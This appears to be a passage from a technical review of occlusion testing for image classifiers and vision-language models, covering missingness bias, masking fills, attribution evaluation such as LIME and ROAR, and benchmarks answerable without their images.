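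Another experiment covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the image with squares from 1 to 16 pixels wide. Squares of 4 pixels or less reduced Swin's accuracy much more than people's, while 16-pixel squares affected both about equally. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a fine pattern leaves most of the object's shape recoverable, and the good human results support this. Swin's loss of accuracy with small squares therefore seems to be a fault in the model rather than an unavoidable result of missing information.

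Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small occluders contaminate a transformer's tokens by mixing covered and visible pixels in the same patch. Suppose a pattern of squares covers half the image and the transformer uses 16-by-16-pixel patches. If the squares are also 16 pixels wide and line up with the patches, half the tokens are blank and half are clean. If the squares are 1 pixel wide, they cover 128 of the 256 pixels in every patch, so no token is clean. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, the visible parts of the object received much less weight as the occluders shrank below the patch size. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not vary the patch size to test it.

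In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify a picture by matching it to written class names. They used images of 18 types of military vehicle and covered from 0% to 100% of each image in grey. Their robustness score is a model's average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, divided by its accuracy on intact images. Under simulated snow, with flakes 1 to 3 pixels wide, a transformer with 32-pixel patches scored 50.2% and a similar one with 16-pixel patches scored 60.0%. The token hypothesis would predict the higher score for smaller patches.

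But contaminated patch tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a convolutional CLIP model, which has no such tokens, scored only 38.2% under snow. Van Woerden and colleagues point out that early convolutional filters cover small areas, so scattered flakes corrupt many of their outputs, and later layers may not reliably separate that corruption from the vehicle.

Fine occluders reduced accuracy more than coarse ones for every model in the study. PE-Core-L, a CLIP model with 81.0% accuracy on intact images, scored 81.1% with vertical bars but 62.2% with rain. When the occluder hid about 80% of the image, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points with bars and 60.2 with rain.

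### Architecture, training and the choice of score

The vehicle study does not show that training matters more than architecture. The convolutional model and the 16-pixel transformer were equally accurate on intact images, at 34.8%, but their average robustness scores were 48.4% and 61.7%, respectively. The comparison meant to isolate training showed a smaller difference. PE-Core-L averaged 71.8%, against 65.1% for CLIPA-L, a transformer of similar size with an older training recipe. PE-Core-L also took larger images, 336 pixels wide instead of 224, so even this difference may not be due to training alone. Size also helped, with the largest PE-Core model scoring 76.6% and the smallest 56.0%.

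Van Woerden and colleagues also report that adapting a model to the vehicles made it less robust. Before adaptation, CLIPA-L had 55.6% accuracy on intact images. Retraining only its final layer raised this to 84.0% but lowered its robustness score under snow from 54.0% to 36.0%. Retraining the whole network gave 93.3% accuracy and a snow score of 44.5%.

The score divides by accuracy on intact images, so if two models are equally accurate under snow, the one with higher intact accuracy scores lower. Multiplying the score by intact accuracy gives the average accuracy across all levels of snow, which is about 30% for both the original model and the one with a new final layer, and about 42% for the fully retrained one. The model with a new final layer did worse than the original at some levels, however. With 30% of the image under snow, it was right on 43.1% of images, compared with 49.1% for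 the original.

### Chatbots and robots

Occlusion tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also need a baseline measured without the image. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions and also ran the models with no image. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, nine models averaged about 88% with the images and 47 points less without them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, removing the image lowered accuracy by only about 12 points. A flat occlusion curve on MMMU-Pro would therefore be weak evidence that a model copes well with hidden objects, because the model gets many of its answers from the text.

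Covering the centre of the image moderately reduced accuracy on MMBench. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell by 9.0 points for Molmo2-4B and 5.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B. Turning the image upside down, which hides nothing, reduced the nine models' accuracy by 10.3 points on average.

These questions often concern something other than the covered object, whereas Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, asked directly about hidden parts, such as how many tyres a partly covered truck has. They tested 22 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, on 4,588 questions. People did clearly better than all of them, though the human baseline comes from three volunteers who answered 500 questions each. Many models did no better than chance at deciding whether an object was partly covered, and their descriptions of complete objects became less accurate as more was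 hidden. Larger models and longer reasoning helped only up to a point.

In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested robot-control models in simulation by placing extra objects between the camera and the things the robot had to handle. They kept only the scenes where a replay of a successful demonstration still worked, so the task remained physically possible. Five existing models had completed 88 to 96% of the original tasks using the main camera alone, but their success rates fell by 31 to 52 percentage points in the occluded scenes.

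The occluder's location mattered a great deal. OpenVLA, one of the five, succeeded in 67% of tasks when the occluder hid the place where an object had to go, but in only 29% when it hid the object to be grasped. Heavier occlusion doesn't seem to explain the difference, since 30% of the tasks in the first group were heavily occluded and 26% in the second. Grasping an object requires more precise positioning than putting it into a bowl.

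As in the example of the hospital tag and the narrowed joint, redundancy hid what the robot models depended on. A second camera on the robot's wrist added only 2 to 8 points in the original scenes but 22 to 46 points in the occluded scenes.

### Training on damaged images

Several training methods resemble occlusion tests. Cutout blanks a random rectangle in each training image. CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another image and mixes the labels by area, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Mixup blends two whole images. These methods could lead a network to use more of the object, or only make it better at handling holes and pasted rectangles.

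*CutMix* (2019) tested networks on images with a blank centre and on images with everything but the centre blank. Training with Cutout or CutMix improved accuracy considerably, while Mixup helped only slightly. CutMix almost matched Cutout even though its training images contained no blank areas, so familiarity with blank areas can't be the only reason for the improvement.

Kassaw and colleagues' results suggest that such gains may not carry over to real occluders. As the table shows, CutMix raised ResNeXt's accuracy with zebra-print boxes from 26.7% to 48.4%, but its accuracy with real occluders fell slightly, from 49.6% to 48.0%. The network seems to have become better at ignoring pasted rectangles without improving at recognising half-hidden animals. CutMix changed Swin's accuracy by about three points or less for any occluder that hid more than half the object.

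Patch Mixing, the method that Lee and colleagues tested, scatters patches of another image over each training image and mixes the two images' labels. It brought ConvNeXt up to Swin's level on test images with foreign patches, while Swin gained little. The gains were much smaller with more realistic occluders. On ImageNet photographs with pasted cut-outs of objects such as drones and skateboards, it raised the smallest ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9%, while the matching Swin reached 56.5% without Patch Mixing.

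Lee and colleagues also photographed household objects behind real blocks and pieces of cardboard. On these photos, Patch Mixing improved one size of ConvNeXt by about two points and didn't improve the other. Even without Patch Mixing, the larger ConvNeXt scored 48.4%, compared with 44.3% for the matching Swin. The transformer's advantage with foreign patches evidently doesn't hold for every kind of occlusion.

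To check whether the training had changed what the network used, Lee and colleagues computed attribution maps by hiding random parts of 500 images, then measured how much importance fell on the foreign patches. For ConvNeXt, this measure dropped slightly, from 0.0201 to 0.0194 on a coarse grid and from 0.0198 to 0.0196 on a finer one. The measure also counts everything from the original photograph as proper evidence, including the background, so a network would score better if it shifted its reliance from the foreign patches to the water behind a bird.

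Oh and Yun (2024) prove in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* that these methods change which features a network learns in a simplified setting. Each image in this setting has several patches. One holds a feature that indicates the label, one holds strong noise and the rest hold weak noise. Some features are common and others are rare. For example, a cat's face may appear in more photographs than its tail.

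With ordinary training, a network learns the common features. For images with rare features, it can reduce the training loss by memorising the noise, which doesn't help on new images. Cutout sometimes removes the strong noise patch, so memorising it works less well, and the network learns some of the rare features too. A network trained with CutMix responds almost equally to every patch and learns even the rarest features.

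In this theory, the noise is unrelated to the label. The proofs therefore explain how a network can learn a cat's tail as well as its face, but they don't cover a background that correlates with the label. Water that reliably appeared with waterbirds would fit the definition of a feature, so a method that learns all features evenly would presumably learn the water along with the bird.

### Which evidence remains

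An accuracy curve measures how much a model's answers depend on the amount and location of the visible image, but it does not show whether the remaining evidence is core or spurious. Patches are usually removed at random, which gives an advantage to models that rely on spread-out evidence. Suppose a bird fills 20 of an image's 196 patches and the water behind it fills 120. After an experimenter removes 90% of the patches at random, about two bird patches and twelve water patches remain on average, and in about one image in ten no part of the bird is visible. A model that relies on the water could therefore have a flatter curve than one that relies on the bird.

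King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the background in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*. One of their systems identifies the scene first and then picks an object recogniser suited to it. Another combines scene information with the object scores after the recogniser has produced them. Using the background can be sensible when an object is mostly hidden, but it means a gain in accuracy on occluded images may come from greater reliance on the surroundings.

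A model can also get the right answer from the occluder. The videos used to build Kassaw and colleagues' dataset include animals standing behind others of the same class, and the dataset does not mark these cases. A model could label a hidden zebra correctly by recognising the zebra in front of it. In *LIBERO-Occ*, the starting positions for each task differ only slightly, so a robot model may sometimes succeed by reaching to where the object usually is.

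Comparing the effects of obscuring known core and spurious regions, as Singla and Feizi did with noise, is more informative than hiding random patches. But even if covering a bird lowers accuracy the most, the model could be relying on a researcher's ring on the bird's leg.

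## How the filling used for hidden pixels distorts the results

A drop in accuracy after someone covers the bird may also come from the cover itself. With a convolutional network, experimenters have to overwrite the hidden pixels, usually with black or the dataset's average colour, which is close to grey. They also use random colours, noise, a blurred copy of the region, the region's own pixels shuffled, or new content from a generative model. They want a filling that carries no meaning. But black pixels in ordinary photographs belong to things like tyres and night skies, so there is no reason to expect a network to treat black as missing content unless it learned to do so in training.

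### Mazes, crosswords and cartons

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of patches. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Neither network had been trained on images with covered regions. They removed the patches in one of three orders: random, most salient first, or least salient first, with salience taken from an attribution map of a standard ResNet-50.

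When half the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the pattern of black patches. For a photograph of a flatworm, it answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer answered "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

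ResNet-50's answers also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least salient patches first. This alone could mean that it relied on the background, but a network that had only lost some useful background would more plausibly confuse similar animals. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones, while the transformer's stayed related. The researchers measured how close the answers were in meaning using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy.

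Grey, random colours and random noise gave much the same results as black. Blur caused less bias, but it does not really remove the evidence, because people could still roughly recognise an image blurred all over. The bias was also weaker with very large patches. Blacking out patches affected the transformer much less than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens for those patches instead reduced the bias further.

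Jain and colleagues then retrained both networks on images with a random half of the patches missing. After retraining, ResNet-50 kept its original predictions through the removal of far more patches. The transformer's behavior changed little, apparently because it could already handle missing tokens without this training.

The bias can also look like reliance on context. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and compared the networks' labels for the other objects before and after. ResNet-50's labels changed more than the transformer's. Someone testing whether ResNet-50 uses people to recognise skateboards, for example, would therefore tend to overestimate that reliance.

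### What the outline of the cover reveals

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that removing random patches hurt ResNet-50 more than removing the most salient ones first. With black filling, its accuracy averaged over all levels of removal was 18.1% for random patches and 34.0% for the most salient first. If the loss of evidence caused the errors, removing the most salient patches first should have hurt more. They attribute the result to the shape of the blacked-out areas, since scattered squares resemble a maze, while the salient patches mostly form one solid area.

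They propose layer masking, which changes how each layer handles the hole without changing the network's weights. Before each layer of filters, a program extends the visible region slightly into the hole by averaging neighbouring values, so that the filters don't process a sharp edge. The program also tracks which outputs still depend on visible pixels, and the network's final averaging step counts only those. With layer masking, the averages became 57.7% when patches were removed at random and 48.4% when the most salient were removed first, which is the expected order. ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half the patches removed at random, so the black filling probably caused most of its collapse in Naseer and colleagues' experiment.

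The shape of a cover can also reveal the hidden object, as when an experimenter blacks out a pair of sunglasses exactly along their edge. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared covers that followed the object's outline with the same covers cut into quarters and moved to opposite corners. With black or grey filling, the outline helped ResNet-50 identify classes such as sunglasses and obelisk. An experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had recognised the hidden object from its surroundings.

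The filling's colour can also distort the results in the other direction. When the hidden pixels were filled with black, ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, which would make the visible surroundings seem less useful to the network than they were. Training with grey rectangles made ResNet-50 much more tolerant of grey filling, but it still used the filling's outline for some classes.

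### LIME with different fillings

LIME estimates importance from copies of an image with random patches hidden, so any reaction to the filling enters its maps. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each photograph. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, write LIME's final step, the fit to the network's scores, as choosing the simple model g that minimises

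Σ π(x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the damaged copies x′. The network's score is f, the weight π is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The network computes f(x′) from a picture that contains the filling, so the fit cannot separate the effect of the filling from the effect of the missing evidence.

Suppose the knee network predicts grade 2 whenever it detects a white tag in a dark corner of the radiograph. Filling the patch that contains the tag with black erases the tag, so the score for grade 2 drops and LIME gives the patch a high coefficient. Filling it with white leaves a white rectangle in the same place, which may well produce the same prediction as the tag did. If so, LIME gives the patch a low coefficient, even though the network relies on it completely.

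Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight filling colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the highest-scoring patches overlapped. ResNet-50's maps agreed with one another barely more than random maps did. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly because its hidden patches were dropped as tokens, which involves no filling colour, so the agreement isn't evidence that the maps were correct.

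The top-k deletion test is a better check. It hides the k patches with the highest scores and records whether the answer changes. Jain and colleagues tried four maps of patch scores on each network: its own, one from a network of the same design with a different random seed, one from the other design, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the answers at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own maps changed them fastest, followed by those from the transformer with a different seed, while ResNet-50's maps and the random ones had little effect.

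The test also blacked out patches, and if black squares anywhere change the network's answer, even a perfect map will look random. ResNet-50's maps could therefore look random without being worthless. On the ResNet-50 retrained with missing patches, the maps got different scores, and the network's own maps scored best.

Balasubramanian and Feizi kept the test fixed and varied only how LIME hid patches when making its maps. They greyed out the 20 highest-scoring patches in each of 512 images and measured ResNet-50's remaining accuracy, which should be low if the map is good. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had hidden patches with black, 60.9% with grey and 33.4% with layer masking. The filling had therefore damaged the maps. The layer-masking maps also overlapped more with the labelled object, but this is weaker evidence because a correct map of a network that relies on the background should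 not match the object.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Researchers also use deletion tests to rank attribution methods, deleting the pixels that a map scores highest and treating a fast drop in accuracy as a sign of a good map. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much of this drop the filling can cause. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the mean colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

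In their remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, Hooker and colleagues computed an importance map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated this for several shares of replaced pixels, training five networks for each.

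Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all twelve useless features were gone. On photographs of objects, birds and food, input gradients and integrated gradients had seemed to work without retraining, but under ROAR they did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

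Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. Jain and colleagues object that a conclusion about the retrained network may not hold for the original.

This objection is serious for detecting shortcuts. The model that relies on the water behind a bird is right 95% of the time, and a perfect map of this model marks only the water. If the experimenter deletes the water from every image and retrains, the new model can learn the feet, bill and plumage and reach 89.6%. ROAR records a small loss and gives the map a poor score, although the original model would have fallen to 50% without the water. If a map wrongly marked the bird as well, deleting the marked pixels would leave the new model guessing, and the map would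 get a better score. ROAR measures how much information the deleted pixels carry about the label in the dataset, rather than how much the original model relies on them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can score better under ROAR after losing all its information about the model. They also blurred existing maps, which can't add any, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, partly because a blurred map deletes solid areas. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network had 71.0% accuracy when half of each image was deleted as random single pixels, but 28.2% when the deleted half was one random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so these two may have outperformed other methods partly because of the shape of the region they deleted.

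During retraining, the new network also learns to use the shape of the hidden region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels an attribution method would delete. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

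They describe the problem using mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the image with its filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the filled image reveals the mask exactly, and a constant grey fill reveals it almost exactly.

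Rong and colleagues therefore used a filling that is hard to spot. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four adjacent ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, plus a little noise. They then tested attribution methods by deleting the most important pixels first and by deleting the least important first. The two tests should rank the methods in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between them was −0.01 with constant filling and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling.

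Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of deletion, so experimenters can skip retraining and test the original network. But blurred maps still have an advantage with the new filling. They scored better in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons under this test too.

### Generated fillings

The ideal answer for an incomplete image is an average over all the complete images that fit the visible part. A generative model can supply such images, so in principle it provides the best filling. But a single generated image is only one of those images, and the generator may put back what the experimenter removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout hidden, which the generator would most likely fill with another snout. If someone cuts a duck out of a lake scene to test whether a classifier relies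 on water, the generator may well paint in another duck.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, avoid this distortion by using the image generator Stable Diffusion. They use it to repaint the patches that an attribution map ranks highest so that those patches show the classifier's second choice for the image. The map scores well if the classifier's prediction changes to that class. A prediction like "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count, since it probably comes from the damage to the image.

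Cohen and colleagues found that tests with older fillings often failed to distinguish real attribution maps from random ones, for both a vision transformer and convolutional networks. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with the older fillings, while generated filling favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. They suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from the damage that scattered deletions do.

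The test excludes classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw. It also repaints at most half of each image, because beyond that the generator often adds a second object. Even below that limit, painting a cat into a photograph of a dog adds evidence for "cat" as well as removing evidence for "dog", so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original classification depended on the repainted region.

The generator may also alter parts of the image outside the hidden region. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to compare people with 19 vision-language models. To check that its results did not depend on one generator, the study repeated the experiment with a second generator of a different type, and the gap between models and people remained.

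### Whether dropping tokens is free of bias

Recent work often assumes that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) both present token dropping this way, and both use it to find what a transformer relies on.

Dropping a token can't add a colour or a sharp edge, but the remaining tokens keep their positions, so a transformer could in principle infer the outline of the gap. A network that has always received 196 tokens may also react to receiving 98. Jain and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that this second effect is small on ImageNet, but that result may not hold for other data. Dropping also works only on whole patches. When a region's edge cut through a patch, Jain and colleagues dropped the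 whole patch, which removed slightly more than they intended.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its answer could change from "tumour" to "healthy" with the tumour still in view, so using a transformer does not by itself prevent bias from blacked-out patches. They also modified the transformer to ignore hidden patches, and report that a simple correction of the output scores often left less bias than such design changes. On two tabular medical datasets, a decision-tree program's built-in handling of missing values may even have made the bias worse.

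Their measure compares how often the model gives each answer on complete inputs (p) and on damaged ones (p′). The bias is Σ p′ ln(p′/p), summed over the classes. But a positive bias doesn't always mean the model is at fault. Suppose 70% of scans are healthy and a model is always right on complete scans. When every pixel is hidden, the best it can do is answer "healthy" every time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

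The correction replaces the network's output scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and b so that the corrected predictions on images with hidden patches match the network's predictions on complete images, ideally with a separate fit for each share of hidden patches. This can remove a general bias towards predicting "healthy", but it can't restore evidence in the hidden patches.

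### Choosing fillings and controls

No filling is neutral for every network, so an occlusion result is more credible if it holds under several fillings, such as grey, an average of neighbouring pixels and generated content. If the result changes with the filling, the experimenter can't yet attribute it to the hidden region.

An occlusion test also needs a control that covers random regions. Suppose a black rectangle over the hospital tag changes the knee network's answer in 40% of radiographs. If black rectangles away from both the tag and the joint change it in 35%, most of the effect probably comes from the rectangle itself, not from hiding the tag. The control regions should have the same size and shape as the tested region, because scattered pixels and solid blocks behaved differently in Song and colleagues' experiment. Their original pixels should also differ from the filling as much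 as the tested region's do, because a black rectangle in a black corner changes nothing.

Developers who plan to run such tests can choose a transformer that accepts missing tokens, or remove random patches during training so that the network learns to handle gaps. The engineer at the hospital receives a network trained by someone else, and retraining it would produce a different network from the one she set out to study. If it is convolutional and she has access to its layers, she can use layer masking. If she can see only its output scores, she can still fit Sridhar and colleagues' correction.

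## Tests in which accuracy survives removal of the object or the image

In most occlusion tests, researchers hide part of an object and check whether accuracy falls. They also run the opposite test, in which they remove all the evidence that a correct answer should require and check whether accuracy stays above chance. If a classifier can still tell waterbirds from landbirds after the birds have been cut out of the photographs, something else in the photographs must predict the label. For example, classifiers score above chance on ImageNet photographs when shown only the backgrounds.

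Such a result doesn't show that the classifier relies on this information when the bird is visible. A model could go by the bird if it detects one and otherwise by the water, which matches the label in 95% of photographs. It would be right 95% of the time on photographs with the birds removed. But changing the water behind a visible bird would never change its answer, so it wouldn't be relying on the water in those photographs.

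A model whose accuracy falls to chance when the object is removed may still rely on a spurious feature. For example, a network that classifies knee radiographs might use the hospital tag only when it also detects a knee joint. Erasing the joint would then reduce its accuracy to chance, even though the tag determines every prediction on unaltered radiographs.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

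Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image that a network needs. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels S such that

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where c is the class that the network predicts for the complete image, f_c is its probability for that class, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The image x_S keeps the pixels in S and has the dataset's average colour everywhere else.

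To find such a set, a program tries masking each remaining pixel and then masks the one whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. With p pixels, this takes on the order of p² runs of the network, or about 2.5 billion for a 224 by 224 image. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to rank all the remaining pixels at once and masked many at a time.

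On CIFAR-10, the sets of pixels that kept a network 99% confident covered less than 5% of the image on average. On ImageNet, Inception v3, an older convolutional network, needed 9.1% of the image to stay 90% confident. These pixels often lay outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were pixels of sky.

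Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of their pixels left. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see complete images. A small convolutional network, ResNet20, was right on 92.48% of such images and 92.52% of complete ones.

High confidence on a nearly blank picture could be specific to one network. The program searches so many pixel subsets that it may find some that happen to trigger the network used in the search. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with a different random seed classified them with only 25.8% accuracy.

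Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the 5% subsets of the training images and tested them on the subsets of the test images. The ResNet20 networks reached 92.49% accuracy. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% subsets reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the standard version on complete images. A quirk of one network would not help a new network classify new images, so the subsets must contain real information about the labels.

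The retraining results probably overstate how much information the pixel values hold. The program chose the test pixels by running the original network on the full test image and keeping those that supported its prediction. The pixels' positions can therefore reveal that prediction, as the masks revealed the label in Rong and colleagues' experiment. Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem, and ResNet20 networks trained and tested on a random 5% of the pixels were right 50% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

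A sufficient subset also may not be what the network used on the complete image. A photograph of a panda may contain one sufficient subset in the bamboo and another in the animal's face. Carter and colleagues' two search methods found subsets in different places on the same dataset, and the subsets from both methods are sufficient.

They did find some evidence linking small subsets to errors. Subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though networks are less confident on misclassified images and should need more pixels to reach the threshold. Dropping a random 20% of pixels in training and testing made the subsets larger. It also raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5% and lowered it on clean images from 92.5% to 91.0%. But a larger subset is not necessarily better, since it could contain more background.

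### Exam questions without their pictures

An experimenter can remove the whole image from a vision-language model's input and still ask the question. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice medical questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The questions include a short case history, which a doctor would also use, so part of the remaining accuracy is legitimate.

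Gu and colleagues then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of them correctly with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, so a low score without images can result from refusals as well as from reliance on the image.

The original wrong options evidently held much of the information about the right one. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. With images, it rose to 90.9% because the new wrong options were easy to rule out.

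In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without supplying the images. All the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

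Asadi and colleagues measured how far this affects benchmarks with a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on three general and three medical benchmarks, using the same prompts in both conditions. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

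The mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, is not corrected for guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that is right 70% of the time with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random without them. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right on 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, which also gives a score of 71%. Subtracting the 20 points expected from guessing from both figures lowers the score to 57%, which is still high.

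Asadi and colleagues also state that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the points it gained from having them, but other counts in their paper don't fit this. By those counts, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

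Later tests suggest that the image adds much more to accuracy on some benchmarks than on others. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten kinds of question. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports accuracies of 57 to 94% with images and 49 to 60% without, for a set of models that includes Gemini-3.8-Flash.

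### Information in the text and what models do with it

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

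Like Carter and colleagues' retraining, this experiment shows what information a dataset contains. A model given only the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options can outscore radiologists who can see the X-rays, so a high score on ReXVQA can't establish that a model reads X-rays well. The experiment gives much less evidence about how the frontier models reach their answers. They scored lower than the text-only model, so they can't have been making full use of the information in the text.

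*PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) gives a clearer case of models mostly failing to use available information. The researchers paired each of 1,000 images with a sarcastic caption and with one that merely didn't match. A classifier trained only on the captions labelled both correctly for 99.3% of images, because the sarcastic captions came from social media and a model had written the others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not trained on this task, did so for only 13.4%. However, it and three other vision-language models often changed their answers when the researchers inserted surface cues such as hashtags.

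Ahmed and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a model might learn to ignore images. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The lowest average training loss that a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it doesn't. The difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds once the question is known. For yes-or-no questions that the image settles completely, this is 1 bit if the text gives no hint. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, it is only 0.47 bits. When the difference is close to zero, training hardly rewards a model for using the image. The theorem doesn't say which kind of model training will produce, only that the loss can't tell them apart.

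### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Designers who rely on guessing will therefore probably miss some questions that a model can answer without the image. For this reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a study of exam questions, left images out without telling the models.

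Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model assumes an image is present, it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this. But the instruction to guess also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the comparison changed two things at once.

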